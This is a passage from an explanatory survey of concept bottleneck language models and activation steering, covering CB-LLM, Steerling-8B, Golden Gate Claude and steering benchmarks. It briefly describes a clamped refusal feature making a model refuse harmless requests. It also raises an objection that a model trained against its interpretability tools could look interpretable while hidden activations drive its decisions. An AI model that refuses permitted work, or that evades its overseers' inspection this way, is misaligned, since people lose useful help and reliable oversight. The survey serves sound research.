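A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Named concepts alone cannot determine these scores. A model given only the information that an article is about sport can score "match" above "market", but it can't determine whether the next word should be "the", "scored" or a player's name. That choice depends on grammar, facts and the preceding sentences, and nobody could label all of it. Language models with a concept layer therefore also have an unnamed channel, like the concept bottleneck generative models for faces and proteins.

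Like other side channels, the unnamed channel can also encode that the article is about sport, because ordinary training rewards predicting the right token whichever channel carried the information. Setting "sport" to a new value may then have no effect.

### Removing concepts from the unnamed channel

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by training the unnamed channel to carry no information about the concepts. Their design, CB-LLM, starts from Llama3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and passes its last activations to two layers. One layer has a neuron for each concept, and the other has unnamed neurons. Each token's score is a weighted sum of both layers' outputs. The concept neurons can't go below zero, because a negative value for "sport" could mean either no sport or the opposite of sport.

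During training, a small linear classifier tries to guess the concept from the unnamed neurons. The classifier learns to guess correctly, while the unnamed layer learns to make it give every concept the same probability. This is called *adversarial training*, because the two parts have opposing goals. The penalty for the unnamed layer is

L_e = average of Σ p_k·log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the classifier gives to concept k. With four news topics, the penalty is about −0.17 if the classifier gives one topic 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. If it gives each topic 25 per cent, the penalty falls to about −1.39, the lowest possible value. The full training objective adds penalties for wrong concept values, wrong tokens, wrong guesses by the classifier and large weights on the concept neurons. The researchers discard the classifier after training.

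However, a linear classifier cannot separate topics that differ only in the spread of an unnamed neuron's values. The covariance penalty in the model of gene activity also missed such differences.

To steer the model, Sun and colleagues set the neuron for the wanted concept to 100 and all the other concept neurons to 0. The model then wrote passages of 100 tokens, and a separate classifier judged whether each one matched the concept. The table shows how often passages were judged to match. The last column shows what the success rate would be if the passages were spread evenly over the concepts.

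| Training text | Number of concepts | With adversarial training | Without it | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% | 50% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 50% |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% | 25% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% | 7% |

Sun and colleagues describe control without adversarial training as close to random. This fits the film reviews, but for news and encyclopedia entries the success rate was still two to three times what chance would give. The unnamed channel had therefore weakened control through the concepts but not eliminated it.

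The researchers measured fluency by *perplexity*, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. A perplexity of 13 means the other model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely tokens.

| Training text | CB-LLM | CB-LLM without adversarial training | Ordinary fine-tuned Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 116.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 13.0 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
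| News | 18.3 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 37.6 | 35.1 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training nearly doubled perplexity for film reviews but raised it by 7 per cent or less for the other datasets. The largest relative increase over the ordinary model was on Yelp reviews, where perplexity roughly doubled. Sun and colleagues consider these differences minor because perplexity can reach about 500 when text is not fluent.

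The steering tests began from a prompt containing only a start-of-text marker, so the unnamed channel had no earlier words that pointed to a different topic. Control would probably be weaker if a user set "sport" halfway through an article about interest rates, because the model would be continuing from several hundred words about finance. The concepts were also the datasets' own categories, and each text had exactly one.

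Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four named neurons. Two detect whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and two control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. The chatbot identified harmful requests with 99.96 per cent accuracy on the test set, and its replies followed the setting of the control neurons 91.37 per cent of the time. Because detection and control use different neurons, a developer can require a harmless reply without mislabelling the request.

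### When a neuron learns more than its name

Sun and colleagues' text-classification models have no unnamed channel, but their concepts can still carry information beyond what their names describe. In one model, the researchers switched off the concept "overpriced" because people in different places disagree about what counts as expensive. This changed the classification of 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive. A second language model classified 2,162 of them (79 per cent) as complaining about prices. For the rest, either the second model missed the complaint or the concept's neuron had responded to something else.

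The way the researchers made the training labels could cause the latter. They scored each concept by how similar its description was to the review, then set the score to zero if the concept belonged to a different class from the review. A negative review that praised the "clean and inviting ambiance" would therefore get a zero for that concept. A neuron trained on these labels learns partly about ambiance and partly about whether the reviewer was satisfied. Setting these scores to zero raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1 to 98.1 per cent, but it also leaked the review's class into the concept labels.

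### Steerling-8B and its three channels

CB-LLM's text generators had at most 14 concepts. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model of similar size with more than 33,000 concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical report, describes the model. Guide Labs ran all the tests of Steerling-8B described here, and a language model rated the text in the steering tests.

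Guide Labs first had a language model tag 44 million passages of text. The company then grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, such as "tenant-landlord legal relations", and trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus. Steerling-8B also has 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which it learns without labels. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that these include British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" across six languages. These concepts carry information during training without having names, though a person can name some of them afterwards.

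Most language models write strictly from left to right. Steerling-8B instead works on blocks of 64 tokens, starting with every position in a block masked and filling the positions in over several steps. For each position, the network produces a list of activations, h, called the *hidden state*. The concept layer divides it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, multiplies the activation of each named concept by that concept's direction and adds up the results. The unknown part, u, does the same for the unlabelled concepts. The *residual*, ε, is whatever remains, h − k − u. Each token y has a fixed list of weights, W_y, and its score is

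logit of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the products. Suppose the known part adds 1.5 to the score for "lease", the unknown part adds 2.5 and the residual adds 1. The score is then 5, and the formula gives each part's exact contribution.

By definition, though, the residual contains everything that the other two parts leave out. The three parts therefore always add up to the original hidden state, no matter how badly the concepts describe the text, and the final step receives the same activations as it would without the division. Steerling's layer sorts information into named and unnamed parts but does not limit how much reaches the final step, whereas the predictor in the knee model received only ten numbers.

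An intervention on the known part has to hold the residual fixed. If a user raises the known part's contribution from 1.5 to 3 and the other parts stay the same, the score rises from 5 to 6.5. If the software instead recalculated the residual from its definition, the residual's contribution would fall from 1 to −0.5 and the score would stay at 5.

Guide Labs discourages the model from relying on the residual by randomly dropping it during training, at a rate of 10 per cent at first and 30 per cent in a later phase. A smaller trial model trained without a residual levelled off at about 31 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, compared with 36 per cent for the one that had it. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are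 hard to compare because the trial model never had a residual, while the finished model was trained with one.

### How much goes through the named concepts

The company measures the role of the concepts by their share of each score, ignoring plus and minus signs:

concept contribution = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) ÷ (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The table gives this measure and three others before and after *mid-training*, a shorter second phase of training that Guide Labs used to fix problems from the first.

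| Measure | Before mid-training | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Match between concept names and favoured tokens, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 |
| Overlap between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Error in detecting named concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The contribution of 0.876 includes the unknown concepts, so the named concepts may account for much less than 87.6 per cent of each score. For example, if the named concepts contributed 0.2, the unknown concepts 3.3 and the residual 0.5, the formula would give 0.875, although the named concepts supplied only 5 per cent of the total. A separate figure for the named concepts would better indicate how much control their names offer.

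For the second measure, a language model rates how well each concept's name and description match the tokens that its direction favours most. The third measure checks only whether the known and unknown parts rise and fall together, so it could miss the same differences in spread that a linear classifier misses. The release announcement reports a detection score of 0.962 on new text, using the same ranking measure as the chest X-ray study.

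### Steering by adding a direction

In the knee model, an intervention replaced a concept's value. Steerling-8B's usual steering method leaves the concept values alone and changes the activations that they are computed from. Each concept has a direction, which the method scales to a length of 1 and calls e. At every masked position, and at every layer from a chosen one onwards, it adds a multiple of that direction:

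new activations = old activations + γ·e

The changed activations then pass through the later layers before reaching the concept layer. The formula for the scores describes only the final step, so it does not give the full effect of these additions in advance.

The same γ has a larger effect on the scores for some concepts than for others. Madsen and colleagues therefore calculate it separately for each concept:

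γ = τ ÷ peak

The peak is the most that one unit of the direction would raise any token's score, and τ is a target shared by all concepts. For example, if τ is 3 and one unit of the "tenancy law" direction raises its most affected token's score by 0.5, γ is 6. With the same τ, if one unit of the "cooking" direction raises its most affected token's score by 2, γ is 1.5. In both cases the most affected token's score rises by 3, which makes that token about 20 times as likely relative to a token that the direction does not affect.

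This calibration equalises the direct effect of a single addition on one token. Adding the direction at several layers can have a much larger total effect, and the layers in between may amplify or weaken it. If a concept has a high peak because its direction strongly favours one odd token, it gets a small γ, even if its other tokens need a stronger push.

### Suppressing a concept without promoting others

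Subtracting a direction lowers the scores of tokens that the direction promotes, but has the side effect of raising the scores of tokens that it suppresses. When Guide Labs subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, tokens such as "ISBN" and "Publisher" became less likely, while unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

The company's solution is to subtract only from the tokens that the concept favours:

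new score = old score − s × max(0, a)

Here a is how much one unit of the concept's direction changes the token's score, and s is the suppression strength. Suppose s is 2, and a is 3 for "Publisher" and −2 for "breakpoints". Plain subtraction would lower "Publisher" by 6 and raise "breakpoints" by 4. The gated version also lowers "Publisher" by 6 but leaves "breakpoints" unchanged.

Guide Labs combines the gate with a second method, which adds the direction with a negative γ at the earlier layers. The gate does not apply to the second method, so that method could still make unrelated tokens more likely. Suppression also acts on tokens regardless of their meaning in context. "Penguin" was one of the tokens most strongly suppressed for publishing, so a model with this setting might also avoid the word in an article about birds.

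The company has also suppressed a concept by setting its activation directly. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes removing the contribution of "tenant-landlord legal relations" while the model continued a question about a withheld deposit. This is clamping in the strict sense, but Nguyen gives an example without a success rate.

### What the steering tests measured

Guide Labs had a language model give each steered passage two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. Guide Labs then combined the two average scores using the harmonic mean, 2ab ÷ (a + b). Nguyen tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, and the technical report describes a test of 72 randomly chosen concepts using a fixed prompt.

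| Test | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, no steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Nguyen, steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before mid-training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

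Steering clearly changed what the model wrote about but somewhat reduced the quality of its writing. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt worked about as well overall. Before mid-training, prompting had a higher combined score than steering, and steering after mid-training still scored slightly below that earlier prompting score. The company reports no prompting score for the model after mid-training, but that score would probably have improved too.

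The averages also don't show whether each passage scored well on both measures. If half the passages scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though every passage had failed on one measure. When Guide Labs calculated the harmonic mean for each passage and then averaged the results, the final model scored 0.963 instead of 1.148.

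Before mid-training, the activations of roughly a third of the concepts stayed near zero, however strongly the researchers added the concepts' directions. This can happen because the model uses one set of parameters to detect a concept and another for its direction, and the first phase of training did not require the two to correspond. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the model not having been trained with added directions.

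The researchers therefore trained the model to respond to added concept directions. In four short phases, they added a concept's direction at positions where the text expressed that concept, using about 400 million individually labelled tokens. One loss term, −log(activation), rewarded the model for detecting the added concept. The other rewarded it for giving more probability to words unusually common in text about the concept. Like the fine-tuning of the chest X-ray classifier, this trains the network to respond to edits, so the same caution applies when edits succeed afterwards.

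A trial with 10 billion tokens separated the effect of these lessons from that of ordinary mid-training. Ordinary training alone raised the harmonic mean from 1.020 to 1.088. Adding the steering lessons raised it to 1.189 and hardly changed scores on general benchmarks. The final model scored lower, at 1.148, perhaps because its mix of training text was different or because much more ordinary training followed the lessons.

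### Reducing harmful answers

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies concept control to safety, testing Steerling-8B on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The first method suppresses the concepts that are active while the model writes a harmful answer. The second copies the pattern of concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes it on the model's response to a different prompt.

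Guide Labs says this reduced the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80 to 29 per cent, a larger effect than fine-tuning a LLaMA model of the same size on 10,000 corrective examples. Because the comparison involved two different models, it does not isolate the effect of the method. The prompts were also all from harmful categories, so the test did not measure how often the controlled model would refuse a harmless request. Imposing the concepts of a refusal on every prompt would make harmful answers rare, but it would also make most other answers useless. The company says it has only begun to test how reliable the approach is.

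### The cost in general ability

Across seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent. Two open models from 2023, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, averaged 48.2 and 49.3 per cent. Four later models of similar size averaged 60.0 to 67.3 per cent. All six used 2 to 16 times as much training computation as Steerling-8B, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training.

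To measure the effect of the layer itself, Guide Labs trained pairs of smaller models with and without it, using several amounts of computation. The company concludes that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays constant with scale. The comparison is complicated because the layer makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models but only about 4 per cent at 8 billion parameters. The largest pair also used only about 1/250 of the computation used to train Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B only with other developers' models, not with a model of the same size that lacks the concept layer.

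### The objection to training for interpretability

simulus, in *simulus shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, raised an objection soon after the release. Guide Labs trains the model so that its concept activations match human labels. According to simulus, this looks like "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool that people use to inspect it. A model could learn to produce activations that fit the labels while other activations drive its decisions. It would then appear interpretable even though the named concepts had little or no effect.

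The technical report contains a possible reply to this objection. In Steerling-8B, the known concepts are terms in the sum that gives each token its score, so changing one term while holding the others fixed changes the score by exactly the amount the formula gives. Madsen and colleagues call this *causal faithfulness*. It rules out the extreme case in which the concept layer has no connection to the output.

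It does not guarantee that the connection is strong or that the names are right. The known part could contribute very little to the output while the unknown part contributes most of it, and readers could not tell this from the published contribution figure. The report also acknowledges that a concept called "sports" could carry hidden information about gender. The formula would still correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but the name would describe only part of what had changed.

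One of the company's own trials shows that ordinary benchmarks can miss a poor match between concepts' names and their activations. Early in training, the model often receives the true concept labels in place of its own predictions. The researchers kept doing this half the time in one version of a small model and phased it out completely in another. Both versions did equally well on measures of general ability, but the match between concept names and the tokens those concepts favoured rose to about 3.7 out of 5 in the first and stalled near 2.6 in the second.

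Other evidence supports the company's case. Steerling-8B already scored 3.73 on this measure before the steering training, when no part of its training had directly rewarded a concept's direction for favouring related words. It also kept its score during mid-training, even though the researchers had phased out the true labels by then. The steering results add some support, since adding a concept's direction usually produced text about that concept.

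Guide Labs also tested the concept names on people. Annotators saw lists of words typical of text with a given concept, and judged the list to form a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of responses and to be incoherent in 17 per cent. In a blind comparison, annotators gave the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. These results suggest that most names suit the labelled text, but they can't show whether the model's activations carry the same meaning, because the annotators judged words from the training data and not the model's behaviour.

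The evidence therefore shows that the named concepts have some effect, but they may still explain only a small part of the model's decisions. A shuffling test like that of Shi and colleagues would help. Researchers could set the known concepts to their correct values, then to values from unrelated passages, while holding the unknown part and the residual fixed. If predictions barely changed, the named concepts would matter little. Even a good result would apply only to the final step, not to the earlier layers that determine which concepts become active. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

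### Several concepts at once and unfamiliar prompts

A real assistant would need control over several concepts in a conversation that is already under way. Nguyen gives the example of a health assistant that must take the law into account when offering medical guidance. Steerling-8B can combine concepts by adding their directions and scaling the sum to a length of 1. If the original directions have lengths of 3 and 1 and lie at right angles, the combined direction has a component of about 0.95 along the first and 0.32 along the second. The concept with the longer direction would dominate, even if the user wanted equal amounts of both.

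Nguyen illustrates combined steering with examples but gives scores only for single concepts. The model in those tests was not trained to follow instructions, and the passages in the technical report's tests were only 128 tokens long. Guide Labs' steering scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a setting would hold through a long conversation. *Alignment Without Retraining* used prompts that pushed the model away from the desired answer, but it measured refusals, not control over topics.

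*Steerable by Design* (2026) sets out a stricter test for unfamiliar concepts. It uses 100 concepts that were absent from every stage of the model's training and pairs each with the same ten instructions, which are unrelated to the concepts. A good reply has to express the concept and still follow the instruction. The Steerling-8B tests instead used concepts from the library that the model had trained on.

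In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) measured control over several attributes at once. They extended the CB-LLM design to control the sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense of restaurant reviews. Each attribute is represented by a code of 32 numbers instead of a single neuron. During training, an encoder computes these codes from existing reviews, but a user who wants a new review has to get the codes another way.

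An obvious method is to search for codes that the model's own attribute classifiers label with the wanted values. The search found such codes, but across four language models, the restaurant reviews generated from them had the right attributes 41 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 per cent for guessing. Many were repetitive loops or had nothing to do with restaurants, and a language model rated none of a sample of 20 as a fluent review.

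The search had produced codes unlike any in training. They were about 3.3 to 3.7 times as far from the training average as the code of an actual review. In one model, they changed the activations about 40 times as much as an actual review's code did. An arbitrary value such as CB-LLM's 100 could carry a similar risk, although that value worked in Sun and colleagues' tests.

Adding a penalty for straying from the training codes raised accuracy to between 53 and 57 per cent in the two models tested. Bing and Shao got better results with a simpler method, training a small network to predict the average code for each combination of attributes, so that a user only has to supply the labels. On a combination absent from training, accuracy was between 55 and 76 per cent, depending on the language model. But these figures are averages over the four attributes. If each attribute were right 76 per cent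 of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of the reviews would have all four right.

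## Clamping features found inside a trained language model

CB-LLM and Steerling-8B were built with layers of named concepts. Most language models have no such layer, so anyone who wants to set a concept must first find it among unlabelled activations. The best-known attempts use a sparse autoencoder, which Motzkus and Bernhard also used to rewrite a driving planner's activations as features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

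Researchers train the autoencoder on activations recorded from the language model. Its encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature values, z. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up fixed directions, d, one for each feature:

rebuilt x = b + z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + z₃·d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point. Feature values can't go below zero. If every direction has a length of 1, training minimises

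|x − rebuilt x|² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises large feature values. Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero and the three available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x exactly with values of 3 and 4 for the first two features, or with a value of 5 for the third alone. The second term is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. Over many examples, this penalty leaves most features at zero on any given input.

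This training doesn't specify any concepts. Afterwards, a researcher or another language model looks at the texts that give a feature its highest values and names the feature by describing what those texts have in common.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then the AI company Anthropic's medium-sized chatbot model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65 per cent of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

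One feature was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The feature's highest values almost always occurred for references to the bridge, while lower values also occurred for other San Francisco landmarks.

To clamp a feature, researchers replace its value with a chosen number and rebuild the activations. The rebuilding is never perfect, so they first record the error and add it back afterwards, a procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out in full. If the real activations in the example were (3.5, 4) and the autoencoder rebuilt them as (3, 4), the error would be (0.5, 0). Clamping the third feature at 10 instead of 5 gives (6, 8), and adding the error gives (6.5, 8). The whole procedure therefore amounts to

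new x = x + (chosen value − current value)·d

The later layers receive everything else in x as before. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent in the error. The error and the millions of other features are side channels, and some of those features may carry information about the same concept.

### Golden Gate Claude

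In experiments Anthropic published in May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The company then turned up this feature in a version of the model that it put online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, this version recommended spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

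The announcement called this a precise, surgical change, made without telling the model to pretend or training it on new text. The change was precise in that it moved the activations along one known direction, but its effect on behaviour was much less selective, since most replies mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant. The override was also extreme, because it set the feature to ten times its highest recorded value, which could not be the correct value for any text.

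Other features gave results that are easier to check. One was active on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it at three times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for correct code. At minus five times its maximum, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers. When they clamped it at five times its maximum, Claude said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3, and described the function as adding its inputs.

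These effects match the features' names in considerable detail. But the researchers chose features with clear meanings and showed individual examples, so the experiments don't indicate how often steering works or what else it changes.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported on both questions. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views from the autoencoder with 34 million features. For each feature, they added multiples of its direction to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, at nine strengths between −20 and 20, and gave the model multiple-choice tests at each strength. Two tests measured general and medical knowledge, one measured nine kinds of social bias, and others measured opinions on abortion and immigration.

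Steering strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on the knowledge scores. Outside that range the scores dropped sharply, and the limits were about the same for all 29 features. In an example from the appendix, the researchers had Claude complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question while they increased a feature named "gender bias awareness". At a strength of 5, Claude completed the sentence with "she" and added a comment about the history of nursing. At 12, it ignored the nurse and rambled about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

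Some features had the expected effect within the useful range. Moving the "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, and moving the "left-wing" one the same way decreased it by 47 per cent. Others had surprising effects:

- Turning up "gender bias awareness" raised the score for gender bias by 10 per cent, although a user might expect awareness of bias to reduce it. It also raised the score for age bias by 13 per cent.
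- The "pro-life" feature increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent. A feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs increased it by only 3.9 per cent.

Anthropic explains that the researchers named features by the texts that activate them, and that a feature's effect on the output may not match those texts. For example, a feature that is active when people discuss gender bias may make the model discuss gender bias more, become more biased, or both.

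The two most promising features were about neutrality and multiple perspectives. Turning them up tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17 per cent compared with no steering, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. The neutrality feature reduced accuracy slightly.

*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) also reports a test of plain instructions. The model chose anti-abortion answers 12.8 per cent of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 83 per cent when told that it generally opposed abortion. It chose anti-immigration answers 16.3 per cent of the time under the first instruction and 51.5 per cent under the second, even though neither mentioned immigration. Instructions can therefore have large off-target effects too. Some of steering's off-target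 effects may come from opinions that often occur together in the training text, and a cleaner feature would not necessarily remove them.

The test covered only 29 of millions of features, and the steering applied to the question as well as the answer, so it could change how the model processed the question. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar drawbacks in a much smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, where clamping a refusal feature also made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on tests of facts and reasoning.

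### Three ways to impose a value

Anthropic's two studies describe different operations. Adding a fixed amount shifts every input equally, whereas clamping shifts some inputs much more than others. A third approach, which Buurmeijer and colleagues used with robots, makes only the smallest change needed to reach a target.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, use the third approach, with a small classifier in place of a sparse autoencoder. To control toxicity, for example, they collect a language model's activations while prompts lead it to write toxic and harmless text. About 100 pairs of prompts are enough. They then train a classifier on the activations e:

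probability of toxic output = σ(w·e + b)

Training sets the weights w and the number b, and σ converts a score into a probability. The steering direction is v = w ÷ |w|, which is w scaled to length 1.

Adding ε·v to the activations changes the classifier's score to

w·(e + ε·v) + b = (w·e + b) + ε·|w|

because w·v = w·w ÷ |w| = |w|. Each unit of ε therefore changes the score by |w|. To reach a target probability p, the new score must equal log(p ÷ (1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. Solving for ε gives

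ε = [log(p ÷ (1 − p)) − (w·e + b)] ÷ |w|

Suppose the classifier's score is 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95, and the length of w is 2. If the user wants a probability of at most 0.02, the target score is log(0.02 ÷ 0.98) = −3.892, so ε = (−3.892 − 3) ÷ 2 = −3.446.

The table shows the classifier's probability of toxic output under each of the three approaches, for this input and two others. The fixed amount is the one just calculated.

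| Score before | Probability before | Fixed amount added | Clamped at the target score | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −5 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The fixed amount is too small for the first input and needlessly large for the last. Clamping raises the last input's probability to the target, which makes that input slightly more toxic by the classifier's measure. The calculated change avoids both problems. Similar bounds can apply to a chat model's persona.

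To control several concepts at once, Zhang and colleagues search for the smallest total change that meets every target. This matters when the directions overlap. For example, suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the user wants to raise the reading along each by 3. Adding 3 units of each would raise both readings by 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. Solving for both together gives 2 units of each, which raises both readings by 2 + 1 = 3. When they tested the method on continuing film reviews, gradually increasing "sports" made the text more about sports while its sentiment and formality stayed fairly stable. When they added fixed amounts instead, the topic barely changed, but sentiment and formality varied considerably.

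To measure the effect on the text itself, the researchers gave Llama-2-7b-chat 1,000 highly toxic prompts and scored its replies with a separate toxicity detector.

| Method | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.181 | 13.7 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 0.191 | 60.0 |
| Fixed amount added | 0.162 | 34.1 |
| Calculated amount, classifier trained on prompts | 0.123 | 8.2 |
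| Calculated amount, classifier trained on checked replies | 0.088 | 21.3 |

The best version halved toxicity. The "checked replies" row uses only training examples in which the model's reply was toxic or harmless as intended, so the direction reflects what the model wrote as well as what it was prompted to write. On the version of Llama without chat training, toxicity fell only from 0.415 to 0.349 at best. Sentiment was harder to control. On the chat model, the better version of the method continued a negative film review in a positive tone 56 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for an instruction.

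In another of their examples, setting the topic to "sports" had an off-target effect. The model still refused to explain how to make a bomb, but its refusal included a warning against dangerous sports equipment.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen methods on a larger scale in *AxBench*. They used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 and took activations from two layers of each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published names of sparse autoencoder features.

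For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while a method steered it. A language model then gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any one gets 0 overall. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other half to calculate the reported scores. They also tested how well each method detected the concept in text, using the ranking measure from the chest X-ray study, on which guessing scores 0.5.

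| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature with the matching name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights. Difference in means takes the average activations for text with the concept, subtracts the average for text without it, and uses the result as the direction. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, jointly trains one direction to detect the concept and to steer the model.

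Prompting scored highest, and its lead was wider on the larger Gemma model. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while sparse autoencoder features scored below 0.2 on both. Increasing the strength of any method that changes activations made the model follow instructions less well.

The table also shows that how well a method detects a concept has little to do with how well it steers the model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Replacing an autoencoder feature with one that detected the concept much better did not improve steering. These results fit Emneby and colleagues' finding that probes can rely on directions the model does not use.

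Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the features' names were part of the problem. An automatic system wrote the names, and it tends to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. If a feature named "bridges" actually represents large public works, a judge looking for bridges will give it a lower score even if it steers the model well.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation on the larger Gemma by naming features differently. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They kept the 50 best matches that passed a check on how strongly the feature affected the output, and chose a separate clamping value for each feature, between 100 and 575.

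On several forums, the chosen features steered about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA fine-tuning. Random features with their original names did about as badly as before, so the improvement did not come from more lenient scoring. Leaving out the check on the output made little difference, which surprised the researchers, who had expected that matching a tag would not be enough to make a feature steer.

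Prompting still worked better, partly because simple names like "baseball" also made prompts more effective. The results are hard to compare with those of *AxBench*, because *AxBench* started from sampled concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen started from thousands of features and kept the ones with the clearest names. Their result shows that good features exist, but a user who needs to control a particular concept may not find one for it. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

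In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used a benchmark of 512 concepts, including fears, moods and areas of expertise. They learned directions by comparing Llama-3.1-8B's activations on prompts with and without an added instruction, such as one to act like someone afraid of marriage.

A language model has separate activations for each token, so a researcher has to choose which token to use. Chat prompts end with a few formatting tokens that introduce the assistant's reply. When Davarmanesh and colleagues used the first of these, they could steer the model towards 74.5 per cent of the fears, compared with 10.3 per cent when they used the third. For moods, the third token worked better, at 99 per cent compared with 72.5 per cent for the first.

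They solved this by choosing, at each layer, the token that drew most heavily on the added instruction, which raised the average success rate from 49 to 78 per cent. The rate rose to about 95 per cent when they also graded the training examples by how much they drew on the instruction and steered only the layers where this was significant. Their yes-or-no measure is not comparable with the *AxBench* scores. But the result means that a failure to steer may come from the method used to find the direction, so *AxBench*'s low scores are not a limit on what steering can achieve.

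### Readable features and steerable features

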